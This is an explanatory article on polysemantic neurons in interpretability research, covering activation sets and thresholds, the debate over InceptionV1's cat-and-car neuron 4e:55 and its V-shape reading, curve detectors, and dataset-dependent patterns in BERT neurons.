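# Polysemantic neurons: judging whether a neuron's activating examples share one concept

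## Neurons, their activating examples, and what "polysemantic" means

A polysemantic neuron is a unit in an artificial neural network that responds strongly to several apparently unrelated kinds of input. The standard example is a neuron in an image classifier that fires for cat faces and for the fronts of cars. A monosemantic neuron responds to one recognisable thing, such as French text. Both terms come from interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside trained networks.

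Researchers usually classify a neuron by collecting inputs that activate it and looking for what those inputs have in common. They call the neuron monosemantic if they find one shared concept, and tend to call it polysemantic and hard to interpret if they find none. How reliable this judgment is depends partly on what the neuron does and on how its examples are selected and presented.

### What a neuron computes

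A neuron takes in a list of numbers and puts out one number. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple function, the nonlinearity:

$$a(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i\, z_i(x) + b\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the input to the whole network, the $z_i(x)$ are the numbers from the layer below, and training sets the weights $w_i$ and the bias $b$. A common choice for $\sigma$ is ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose the incoming numbers are 1, 0 and 2, the weights are 0.8, −1.5 and 0.3, and the bias is −1. The total is 0.4, so the neuron outputs 0.4. If the second incoming number changes from 0 to 1, the total falls to −1.1, so the output is 0.

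That output is the neuron's activation on $x$. A neuron "fires" when its activation is large, and the term means only that. The arithmetic contains no reference to concepts such as cats or French, so a researcher has to infer any meaning from other evidence, most often the inputs that produce large activations.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a neuron has a separate activation at each token. In many image models, a neuron has a separate activation at each patch of the picture. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) uses one formula for both. To give a whole sentence or picture a single number, researchers have to pool these values, for instance by taking the largest or the average, and pooling loses information. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), which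 searched language models for neurons that track particular properties of text, notes that averaging over a French passage makes a neuron for French nouns indistinguishable from one for French verbs.

Gurnee and colleagues also use "neuron" only for values taken immediately after the nonlinearity. The nonlinearity acts on each value separately, which is some reason to think a single value might mean something by itself. By this definition, the smallest model they studied (70 million parameters) has about 12,000 neurons, and the largest (6.9 billion parameters) has about 524,000.

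### The activation set

Take a dataset $D$ and a threshold $t$. The neuron's activation set is every input in the dataset on which its activation passes the threshold:

$$A_t = \{x \in D : a(x) > t\}$$

Alternatively, a researcher can fix a number $k$ and keep the $k$ inputs with the highest activations. The highest few are called the top examples, and a judge usually sees only these. An activation set is coherent if a judge can find one concept that covers its members, and mixed otherwise.

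Nobody has a principled value for $t$. In *Learning from Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2023) count a neuron as activated when its output is further than some threshold from its average, in either direction, and they concede that how to set that threshold "remains to be explored". Both directions matter because a neuron's output can drop when its feature appears, as it does for a monosemantic neuron in *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) whose average output is well above zero. The set $A_t$ would miss the inputs that matter for such a neuron. This is one reason to read the positive and negative sides of a neuron's range, its two poles, separately.

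### Features, directions and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network is thought to represent. Gurnee and colleagues add that most humans should be able to recognise the property, and acknowledge that the field has no agreed definition of a feature. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which set out much of this vocabulary, identifies features with directions. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, such as 0.6 times one neuron plus 0.8 times another. The simplest direction is a single neuron.

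Wang and colleagues define "monosemantic" by dividing all inputs into non-overlapping classes, one per feature. A neuron is monosemantic if it is active on every input in one class and on no others. Real text is harder to divide this way, since a paragraph can be in French and about cooking at the same time. Whether a neuron counts as monosemantic also depends on who chose the classes. Wang and colleagues note that one earlier study worked with about 100 features and another with up to 100,000.

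In toy models, where the experimenter builds the features, researchers can score how monosemantic a neuron is. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) divides a neuron's strongest response to any one feature by the sum of its responses to all of them. A neuron that responds only to two features, at 0.9 and 0.1, scores 0.9. The paper counts a neuron as monosemantic if it scores above 0.999, but calls the exact cut-off arbitrary. Nobody has the full list of features for a real network, so people can't compute this score and look at the neuron's activating examples instead.

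A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. Gurnee and colleagues reserve the term for neurons that respond to pairs like dice and poetry. They call a neuron that fires for knives, forks and spoons "faceted", because those features are related.

Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. This would explain polysemantic neurons, because each neuron would take part in several features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active units out of a much larger number, in the hope that each unit matches one feature.

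An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model uses to represent an input, so that a program can compute how similar two inputs are. Lee (2024), in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*, compares word vectors, a kind of embedding, to longitude and latitude, with related words such as "cat" and "dog" close together.

### From examples to a verdict

The usual argument that a neuron is polysemantic has four steps:

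1. Collect the neuron's top examples from a dataset.
2. Look for a concept that covers them all.
3. Fail to find one.
4. Conclude that the neuron has several meanings.

In the last step, the researcher treats a failure to find a shared concept as a fact about the network. By then, the researcher has already chosen the dataset, the threshold, the judge and the grain, meaning how broad or narrow a concept may be. Changing any of these can change the answer.

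Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron in their smallest model for which the dataset and the threshold both matter. On 300 million tokens of held-out text from the Pile, a large public collection, it fired on a wide assortment of phrases, including "prime factors". In 16 of its top 20 examples from 10 billion tokens of the Pile's training text, it fired on the letters "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe". Someone who saw only those 20 examples might well have called it a neuron for a German letter string and missed the other phrases it fires on.

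The judge matters because someone has to think of a concept before anyone can test it. AISafety.info, an introductory site, describes a sensible test. If a neuron that fires for cats and cars really detects sleekness, then snakes and ferrets should activate it too. This test can rule out a proposed concept, but it can't show whether the examples share a concept that nobody has proposed.

Judges also tend to look for a shared meaning when the examples may share something else, such as a spelling. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) uses the word "bank" as its example. For each neuron, the paper compares activations on sentences about financial banks with activations on sentences about riverbanks, and measures the gap in standard deviations. Neurons with above-median activation and a gap below 0.5 count as blind to the sense, and those with a gap above 2 count as selective for it. The top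 examples of a sense-blind neuron could be half about finance and half about rivers, sharing the word "bank" but not a topic.

Experts can continue to disagree about how broad a single concept can be. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire and a co-author of *Zoom In*, argued that most neuron poles in a modern language model have one main job. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. More examples would not settle this disagreement, because it is about the definition.

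### An invented example

The ten snippets below and their activations are made up. They represent all the inputs in a small dataset on which one neuron's activation exceeds 3.

| Snippet | Activation |
|---|---|
| Simmer the stock until it has thickened | 9.1 |
| Fold the egg whites into the batter | 8.7 |
| Toast the cumin seeds in a dry pan | 8.2 |
| Rest the dough for an hour before rolling | 7.6 |
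| Sear the lamb on both sides | 7.0 |
| The appeals court upheld the ruling | 4.8 |
| Whisk the vinegar into the mustard | 4.5 |
| The judge dismissed the claim with costs | 4.1 |
| The court cut the sentence to four years | 3.7 |
| The tribunal found for the tenant | 3.2 |

With $t = 3$, the activation set has six snippets about cooking and four about court rulings, and most judges would call it mixed. For the same neuron, raising $t$ to 6 leaves five snippets, all about cooking. Keeping the top five gives the same coherent set.

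The higher threshold doesn't settle what the neuron detects. The neuron may detect recipes and respond weakly to court rulings only as a side effect, or it may detect both subjects and respond less strongly to court rulings. The table fits both interpretations equally well. If the dataset contained no recipes, as in a corpus of law reports, the same neuron would look like a clean detector of court rulings. A judge who allows broad concepts might even accept all ten snippets as examples of "someone carries out a procedure".

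Real neurons show versions of this. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) reports that the tokens with the highest activations tend to converge in meaning, although a neuron's different groups of tokens overlap across activation levels. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) shows two kinds of polysemantic neuron. In one, different concepts occupy partly separate ranges of activation, while in the other the ranges overlap completely, so no threshold could separate the concepts.

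Raising the threshold can also exclude relevant examples. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that distinguish "social security" from phrases containing only one of the two words, but some unrelated inputs activate those neurons more strongly than "social security" does. A high enough threshold would therefore exclude "social security".

### Three claims that often run together

Someone who calls a neuron polysemantic may mean that its activating examples look unrelated, that it represents several features, or that nobody can interpret it. These claims need different evidence, and none of them implies the others.

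Whether a neuron's examples look unrelated depends on which examples are in the set and who judges them. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata writes that polysemanticity "is often more a claim about the observer than the neuron". He describes a neuron in a frontier language model that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, and found "pr" in both. Top examples can also look uniform when the neuron responds to much else, as the "Schönhe" list shows.

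Claiming that a neuron represents several features requires evidence about what the neuron does in the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), includes this requirement in its definition. Under that definition, a neuron is polysemantic if two distinct concepts both produce large activations and changing those activations by hand alters the model's behaviour on both.

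When Gurnee and colleagues fixed the output of a French neuron at zero in a 70-million-parameter model, the model's prediction error on French text rose by 8% on average, while other text was nearly unaffected. Showing that a neuron is polysemantic would require two such effects, for two unrelated concepts, and a page of top examples doesn't include either measurement. Even with both effects, superposition would be only one of several possible explanations, since, as Barez and colleagues note, polysemantic neurons can arise in a network that has no more features than neurons.

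A mixed set gives the least support to the boldest of these claims, that nobody can interpret the neuron. Olah and colleagues thought that their cat-and-car neuron had several unrelated meanings, but still held that researchers could describe each case in turn. They worried about how much work this would take, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, one connection stands for 25 pairs of meanings. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, have since found that neurons give as sparse a basis as SAEs do for tracing a language model's computations, which would be odd if neurons were not worth studying. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may use concepts people have no words for, so judges might all fail to interpret even a neuron with a single meaning.

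A coherent set of activating examples doesn't prove that a neuron represents only one concept, either. Nanda worries that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, as reported in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The French neuron is one of the cleanest cases in the literature, but it also fires on French names in non-French text. Gurnee and colleagues think it is monosemantic but say that proving this would be extremely difficult. A random sample could miss a rare second feature, so a proof would require deciding what counts as French and then searching billions of tokens.

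## The cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1

Neuron 4e:55 fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars. Its name means that it is unit 55 in the layer mixed4e. It belongs to InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), an image classifier that Google built in 2014 and trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Mixed4e is the seventh of the network's nine main blocks. Units at that depth tend to respond to things like ears and wheels, while units near the input respond to edges and curves.

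Articles from 2017 and 2020 described neuron 4e:55 as having several unrelated meanings. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a co-author of the 2020 article, looked at the same pictures again and concluded that the neuron responds to a V shape.

### How researchers arrived at three meanings

The first account comes from *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article about making pictures that excite a chosen part of a network. Photographs from a dataset show what a neuron fires on, but each photograph contains a good deal besides the thing that excites the neuron. If a neuron fires on pictures of boats, it may be responding to the water. Optimised images are an attempt to separate the two. The researcher starts from random noise, calculates how the activation would change if each pixel changed slightly, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats:

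$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x a(x)$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the step. If whiskers appear in the finished picture, that is evidence that whiskers themselves excite the neuron.

In practice this recipe mostly produces noise, because fine patterns that never occur in photographs can also activate a neuron strongly. Researchers therefore add constraints, for example by blurring the picture at each step, or by shifting and rotating it slightly so that a pattern helps only if it still activates the neuron after being moved. Stronger constraints give more natural pictures, but make it harder to tell which parts come from the neuron and which from the constraint.

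Optimisation also tends to produce one extreme example, which can show a single aspect of what a neuron responds to. *Feature Visualization* deals with this by making several pictures at once and adding a penalty when they resemble each other. To measure resemblance, the method first summarises each picture $k$ in a table $G_k$, called a Gram matrix. The entry for units $i$ and $j$ is the product of their activations, added up over all positions in the picture:

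$$G_{k,ij} = \sum_{\text{positions } p} f_i(p)\, f_j(p)$$

The table records which units are active together, but not where. The diversity term is then minus the cosine similarity of these tables, summed over all pairs of pictures:

$$C = -\sum_{k}\sum_{l \neq k} \frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_k)\cdot \mathrm{vec}(G_l)}{\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_k)\rVert\,\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_l)\rVert}$$

The researcher maximises $C$ together with the activations, so the pictures have to differ from each other while each still excites the neuron.

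Unit 143 in the earlier layer mixed4a shows how the diversity term can help. A single optimised picture contained two eyes and downward curves, and someone who saw only that picture might have taken the unit for a detector of the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some pictures had no eyes and one had upward curves, but they all had fur texture. The dataset examples were also consistent with fur texture, and even included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

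The same method gave cats, foxes and cars for neuron 4e:55. *Feature Visualization* describes neurons like this as "strange mixtures of ideas" and suggests that single neurons may be the wrong units for understanding a network. The paper also looks at combinations of neurons as an alternative, though how to choose them was largely unclear. Random combinations often seemed interpretable, but less often than single neurons.

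Three years later Olah and colleagues wrote that the neuron responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. They ruled out a common property because feature visualisation showed the neuron responding to a cat's eyes and whiskers, to furry legs and to shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature".

The pictures support part of that claim well. If whiskers and metal keep appearing under optimisation, they probably do excite the neuron. The claim that they share no feature is weaker, because it depends on what a person noticed in the pictures. The researchers looked for a feature common to the varied pictures for unit 143 and found fur. When they found no common feature in the pictures for 4e:55, they concluded that the neuron doesn't respond to one.

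AISafety.info reports that researchers ran experiments like its "sleekness" test on similar neurons and got only cats and cars, with no snakes or ferrets, but it does not identify the experiments. Even if the report is accurate, the result is evidence only against properties that snakes and ferrets share. Someone testing for a V shape would have looked for different objects. A handful of optimised pictures is also a small sample for concluding that something never excites a neuron. The description "only cats and cars" was already too narrow in 2017, when the pictures included foxes.

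### Twenty-five meanings for one connection

Olah and colleagues cared about this neuron because they wanted to understand a network's computations from its weights. Suppose one neuron detects wheels, another detects cars, and the weight from the first to the second is large and positive. A wheel then counts as evidence for a car, whereas it would count against one if the weight were negative. Olah and colleagues call a group of linked neurons a circuit, and explaining a circuit consists largely of statements like these.

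Interpreting a connection between two neurons requires knowing what each neuron represents. If each has five meanings, there are 25 possible interpretations of the connection, one for each pair of meanings. In InceptionV1 a connection is often a small grid of weights, for example 5 by 5, but every pair of meanings shares the same grid. A strong positive connection may be useful to the network for only one pair, while other neurons cancel out its effects for the other 24. The researcher can't tell which pair matters by looking at the connection.

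The possible combinations of meanings also multiply with depth, so a path through three neurons with five meanings each has 125 combinations, and a path through four has 625. Olah and colleagues hoped either to "unfold" a network into neurons with single meanings or to train networks that never mix meanings.

If 4e:55 has one meaning instead of three, its connection to a neuron with five meanings stands for five pairs of meanings instead of 15. This makes the connection easier to interpret, but less so if the one meaning is vague. "A V shape is evidence for a cat" explains less than "a cat's face is evidence for a cat", and a researcher who wants to know how the network recognises cats might still have to find out which V shapes the next neuron depends on.

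*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes polysemantic neurons as a significant barrier to interpreting InceptionV1. It applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found curve detectors that researchers had missed when examining single neurons. It also split some polysemantic neurons into parts that were each closer to a single concept. It did not examine 4e:55, which is in a later layer.

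### Seven arguments for a curve detector

The same network contains neurons for which the evidence of a single meaning is much better. In mixed3b, an early layer, Olah and colleagues found a family of neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each member prefers a different orientation. To show that these neurons really detect curves, the article gives seven arguments:

1. **Optimised images.** Pictures optimised to excite the neurons reliably come out as curves.
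2. **Dataset examples.** The ImageNet photographs that excite a neuron strongly contain curves in the expected orientation. Those that excite it moderately tend to contain less perfect curves, or curves at a slightly different angle.
3. **Synthetic examples.** The researchers drew curves with many orientations, curvatures and backgrounds. The neurons fired only near the expected orientation, and did not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners.
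4. **Joint tuning.** When the researchers rotated a photograph that excited one neuron, its activation gradually fell and the neuron for the next orientation began to fire.
5. **Construction.** The weights leading into a neuron amount to a procedure for detecting curves, built mainly from simpler curve and line detectors.
6. **Use.** The neurons that draw on the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces, and use them as one would expect.
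7. **Reimplementation.** The researchers set all the weights by hand, following their own account of how the detectors work. The artificial neurons behaved much like the originals.

These arguments are stronger together because they have different weaknesses. Dataset examples can mislead because objects occur together in photographs. Drawn curves avoid that problem but don't show how the network uses the neuron. The circuit-based arguments (5, 6 and 7) depend much less on the choice of pictures.

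Even so, the seven arguments don't prove that the curve detectors are monosemantic. Olah and colleagues accept that a rare second kind of picture might excite a curve detector, and many of the smaller weights remained unexplained. A later article, *Curve Detectors*, makes the stronger claim that these neurons have no meaningful secondary function, based partly on sorting dataset examples from different levels of activation. Edges and angles excite the neurons weakly, but *Curve Detectors* treats these responses as a natural extension of how the network detects curves, and so as part of the same meaning. Anyone who calls a neuron monosemantic has to decide whether its weaker responses belong to the same concept, and for the curve detectors that decision can be based on a known mechanism.

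*Zoom In* uses only optimised images to argue that 4e:55 does not respond to a single concept, and refers readers to *Feature Visualization* for more detail. For a neuron that detects dogs' heads, it adds dataset examples and calls the two together "already quite a strong argument", but there it is supporting a concept that it can state. Testing 4e:55 with drawn examples or rotated photographs would have required a stated concept.

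### The V-shape reading

Cammarata proposed a shared concept, a V shape, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on the website of his employer, Goodfire, on 15 October 2026. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he describes opening the grid of cat and car pictures, which he had seen hundreds of times, and for the first time spending a few seconds on what they might all show. He thought of the V shape almost at once. He told MIT Technology Review that it took about five seconds, after thousands of hours studying the model, according to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*.

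On this reading, a cat's face narrows to a point and the front of a car forms a V when seen from an angle. HeadTopics reports that the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train also excite the neuron, while round shapes inhibit it. IBTimes UK reports that fox faces and V-shaped flames excite it too. Hindustan Times describes the concept as "pointy objects" and says the neuron doesn't fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

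When Cammarata is stuck on a neuron, he asks how he would describe it to someone else without using groups of nouns. "Cats and cars" is such a group, and it makes the neuron sound arbitrary. Without nouns, a person has to describe outline, texture, position or movement, which objects in different categories can share. Cammarata says he found more than a hundred "generalized pose neurons" in InceptionV1 this way, each responding to a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. As far as he knows, nobody had noticed them before.

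The same literature has good precedents for this advice. The description of unit 143 changed from "dog heads" to a fur texture that a spoon could also have. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues describe neurons that puzzled them at first but turned out to detect fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth areas on the other. These "high-low frequency detectors" seem to help the network find the edges of objects against blurred backgrounds. No everyday noun names what they respond to, but their behaviour is simple once described.

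Neuroscientists have met the same difficulty in animals. Binxu Wang, a research fellow at Harvard, says that calling a cell a "cat neuron" because it responds to a cat can be useful but "can also be a trap", according to the Harvard Gazette's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’*. She says that people choose test images by their own visual intuitions and may leave out the patterns that excite the cell most. She and Carlos Ponce, a neurobiologist at Harvard Medical School, use generative AI to adapt the images to the cells' responses. The history of 4e:55 suggests that this only partly solves the problem. In 2017, optimisation had already largely replaced human choice of images, but people still saw cats and cars in the results.

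Describing a neuron's examples without naming an object can make a shared concept too easy to find. Ears, roofs, collars, open books and table corners all contain a V, so a determined judge could probably find one in many sets of randomly chosen photographs. Anyone proposing the V-shape reading therefore needs to predict which pictures will not activate the neuron as well as which will. The reported inhibition by round shapes matters because it is a prediction that could fail.

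On 30 October Cammarata revised the essay. According to HeadTopics, the revised version says that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they have the V shape in common. This claims less than "it is a V-shape neuron", because a plain V detector would not respond to cats in particular. It fits a suggestion elsewhere in the essay, quoted by thezvi, that researchers should treat a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron whose meanings belong together within the network. The revision narrows the disagreement with *Zoom In*. Both accounts allow that 4e:55 responds to cats and cars, but they differ over whether anything connects the two.

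### Testing both readings

The two readings agree on most of the pictures that made the neuron famous, so those pictures can't show which reading is right. The table shows where the readings differ. In it, "Three meanings" refers to a literal reading of the list in *Zoom In*.

| Picture | Three meanings | V shape | Reported response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's face | Excites | Excites | Excites |
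| Car front seen at an angle | Excites | Excites | Excites |
| Car front seen straight on | Excites | Weak or none | Not reported |
| Cat legs | Excites | Unclear | Excites |
| Fox's face | Not on the list | Excites | Excites |
| Nose of a bullet train | Not on the list | Excites | Excites |
| Corner of a pool table | None | Excites | Excites |
| V-shaped flames | None | Excites | Excites |
| Dobermann's face | None | Unclear | Doesn't fire |
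| Snail's shell | None | Inhibits | Doesn't fire |
| Plain drawing of a V | None | Excites | Not reported |

The pool table and the flames are the best evidence for the V shape. Neither is an animal or a vehicle, so nobody working from the older list would have expected them. The bullet train is weaker evidence, because its shiny front could fit a loose definition of "car fronts". Fox faces add little evidence. *Feature Visualization* had already found foxes among the optimised pictures, so the new reading explains them only after the fact, and a fox's face looks enough like a cat's to fit either reading.

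Pool tables, bullet trains, dobermanns and snails are all ImageNet categories, which suggests that Cammarata found these new examples by looking through more of the dataset. That is a reasonable way to refine an idea, but a weaker test than predicting the neuron's response to pictures chosen in advance, because someone browsing for V shapes will notice the ones that fit. The press accounts don't give activations for any of these pictures either. The V shape would explain most of the neuron's response if the corner of a pool table excited it about as much as a cat's face does, but only a small part if the corner excited it a tenth as much.

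Cat legs are a problem for the V-shape reading. Olah and colleagues list them as one of the three things that excite the neuron, but the accounts in HeadTopics, IBTimes UK and Hindustan Times leave them out. A standing cat's legs usually form an upside-down V, with the point at the top, whereas a cat's face narrows towards the chin. The neuron might respond to a V in any orientation, but that is an extra assumption, and it would broaden the concept to something closer to "an angle" than to "a V". The curve detectors each respond to a narrow range of orientations, so it is worth checking whether 4e:55 does too.

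The neuron doesn't respond strongly to the dobermann, even though the dog has a long, tapering head and often has upright, pointed ears. Someone who knew only that the neuron detects "pointy objects" might well have predicted a strong response. Perhaps the proportions matter, or perhaps the neuron responds to the whole outline of the face and the dobermann's is too narrow. In either case, "V shape" would need a more exact definition, with a range of angles and sizes, before anyone could use it to predict the response to a new animal.

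The optimised pictures are the best remaining evidence for the older reading. When researchers optimised pictures for the curve detectors, they got curves, so if 4e:55 responded only to V shapes, one would expect its pictures to show bare V shapes. Instead, they show eyes, whiskers, fur and polished metal. Some of these details could be a by-product of the method. *Feature Visualization* warns that the pressure to make pictures different can introduce unrelated details, and gives eyes as its example. But it would be surprising if that explained both the cat parts and the car parts.

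A neuron adds up evidence, so both readings could be partly true. For example, an invented neuron might add 2 for a V-shaped outline, 2 for cat parts such as fur or whiskers, and 2 for car parts such as a shiny bonnet. It subtracts 2 for a rounded outline, and its bias is −1. A pointed cat's face gives 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, and so does a car seen at an angle. The corner of a pool table gives 1, as do furry legs with no clear outline. A round-faced cat gives 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The top examples for this neuron would all be cats and cars with V-shaped outlines. Neither "cat-and-car neuron" nor "V-shape neuron" would explain all of its activations, because the pool table has no cat or car parts and the legs have no V-shaped outline.

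Researchers could test whether 4e:55 works like this, because the weights of InceptionV1 are public. As in the work on curve detectors, they could use drawn shapes, filling a V outline and a rounded outline each with fur, polished metal and flat grey. If only the outline matters, all three V shapes should excite the neuron about equally and none of the rounded ones should. If the neuron responds to cat parts and car parts separately, the fur and the metal should matter more than the outline. A mixture like the invented neuron would show both effects, and researchers could use their sizes to estimate how much of the neuron's behaviour the V shape explains. Turning the shapes upside down would show whether orientation matters, and drawing them at different widths might explain the dobermann.

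The weights could also help decide between the two explanations. If 4e:55 gets its input mainly from earlier neurons that detect angled outlines in all kinds of objects, that would favour Cammarata's. The explanation in *Zoom In* would be more likely if the input comes from one group of neurons for eyes and whiskers and another for headlights and bonnets, with little overlap. The weights from 4e:55 to later neurons are also evidence, because a V detector should be useful for recognising many sorts of pointed object, including the trains and the pool tables.

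Nobody appears to have published either experiment by early December 2026. Cammarata has promised a technical companion to the essay, but it will describe his experiments on language models, according to Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o 'pensamento' da IA* (2026). The article also notes that he presents his overall account as a working hypothesis. For now, it is hard to argue that 4e:55 responds only to three unrelated things, given the pool table and the flames, or that it detects only a V shape, given the legs and the whiskers.

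## BERT neurons whose apparent meaning changes with the dataset

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found a shared pattern in most neurons' top examples, but the pattern often changed when they took the examples from a different collection of text. The researchers, who worked at Google, used the base version of BERT, a language model the company released in 2018, without further training.

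### Three patterns for neuron 221

BERT puts a special marker in front of each sentence, and its twelfth and final layer produces 768 numbers for that marker. Bolukbasi and colleagues used these numbers as an embedding of the whole sentence and treated each number as a neuron. For each neuron, they looked for the sentences with the highest activations in four collections:

| Collection | Contents | Sentences | Top examples for neuron 221 |
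|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | Questions about what a song means |
| QNLI | Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | Events, in sentences that open with a date |
| Wiki | A random part of English Wikipedia | 203,736 | Not reported |
| Books | Sentences from online novels | 198,085 | Characters taking out an object |

Someone who saw only the Quora sentences would probably have concluded that neuron 221 detects questions about songs. The QNLI sentences are about a football stadium, an air battle and a record contract, and have little in common except that each begins with a date. The sentences from novels describe people pulling out a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie.

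To find out how common this was, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences, each set from one collection. Some sets held the ten sentences that activated a neuron most, some held the top ten for a random direction (a combination of all 768 numbers with random weights), and some held ten sentences drawn at random. Two annotators judged whether the sentences in each set shared a pattern, which could be a topic, a phrase or even a similar length. They knew which collection the set came from, but not whether it was a random draw.

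| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) |
| Random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 (18%) |
| Random draw | 29 | 4 (14%) | 14 (48%) | 11 (38%) |

Annotators' tendency to see patterns everywhere therefore doesn't fully explain the patterns they found for neurons, but those patterns differed between collections. The researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections, where a neuron with one stable meaning would have one. This figure is rough because the sample is small and the researchers decided by hand which patterns were the same. A judge who allowed broader concepts would have counted fewer.

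There is no reason to expect training to give a random direction a meaning, so if 82% of random directions produce a pattern, finding a pattern is poor evidence that a neuron detects anything. In InceptionV1, however, random combinations of neurons seemed interpretable less often than single neurons.

One likely reason for the difference is that BERT's 768 numbers do not come straight out of a nonlinearity, so they are not neurons in the stricter sense that Gurnee and colleagues use. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, saw a similar difference in the last block of an image model. The correlation between real activations and those predicted from a description averaged 0.35 for neurons taken after the nonlinearity and 0.15 for values that, like BERT's, do not come straight out of one. The BERT study is strong evidence against trusting top examples from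 a single dataset, but weaker evidence about neurons in the strict sense.

### How one direction acquires several patterns

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's embeddings and the narrowness of each dataset. A neuron's activation is one of the 768 numbers in an embedding, so two sentences can both activate the neuron strongly and still differ in the other 767. Sentences with similar content tend to have similar embeddings, and each dataset occupies its own region of the embedding space. A linear classifier could predict with high accuracy which dataset a sentence came from, using only its embedding.

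For any direction, the Quora sentences that lie furthest along it tend to come from one edge of the Quora region, where neighbouring sentences resemble each other. The sentences from the novels that lie furthest along it come from one edge of a different region. An annotator would find a pattern at each edge, but the two patterns need not be related. This argument applies equally to random directions.

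The researchers tested part of this explanation with a locality score. For each direction, they measured how similar the top sentences were to each other and how similar each was to its nearest neighbours in the full space. The score is the overlap between these two distributions, from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.026 for sets of top sentences with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one. This difference matches the prediction and is unlikely to be chance, but both scores are close to 0, so top sentences are usually much less alike than true neighbours. Local similarity probably explains only some of the patterns.

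Unusual sentences also recur across neurons' top-ten lists. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten sentences for 56 neurons, and the most isolated 1% of Quora sentences filled 48% of all top-ten places. Removing these isolated sentences did not eliminate the illusion. Differences between annotators also contributed, since one reported 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6.

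Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT might represent a concept. A global concept becomes steadily more common along some direction from any starting point in the space. A dataset-level concept does this only within the region that one dataset occupies. A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences, with no direction along which it becomes more common. "Questions about what a song means" can't be a global concept for neuron 221, because the pattern disappears in other datasets. It could be a dataset-level concept if such questions became steadily more common as activation rose across the whole Quora dataset. If they cluster only at the highest activations, it is a local concept.

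BERT does seem to have some global directions. The researchers split each collection into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a token's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single collection, it did so for 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs, against 1.7% by chance. In 1.6% of pairs, the frequency moved steadily in the same direction in all four collections, which is about 25 times what one would expect if the collections were unrelated.

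The tokens that most often behaved this way in all four collections were the quotation mark and words like "can" and "is". A reader is unlikely to notice in ten sentences that "can" is slightly more frequent than usual. A neuron may therefore have a stable relation to the text that readers miss in its top examples, while the obvious pattern in those examples changes from one dataset to another.

### More data from the same source

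Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. Later theory helps explain why using more sentences from one source is not a substitute. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) treats finding a neuron's concept as machine learning in reverse, where the researcher looks for a concept that matches part of a network rather than a network that matches a human concept.

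Suppose one scores each candidate concept by accuracy, the share of inputs on which the neuron is active exactly when the concept is present. With $n$ random inputs and $|C|$ candidates, every measured score is then within $r$ of its true value with probability at least $1-\delta$, where

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 1,000 candidates, 10,000 inputs and $\delta = 0.05$, $r$ is about 0.023, so the concept with the best measured score is at most 4.6 percentage points worse than the best candidate.

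The guarantee applies only to the source of the inputs. With enough Quora questions, a researcher could be almost certain of having the best description of neuron 221 on Quora questions. Yan and colleagues also measure stability by resampling a dataset 100 times and counting how often each concept wins, but resampling Quora questions doesn't add text from other sources, such as novels.

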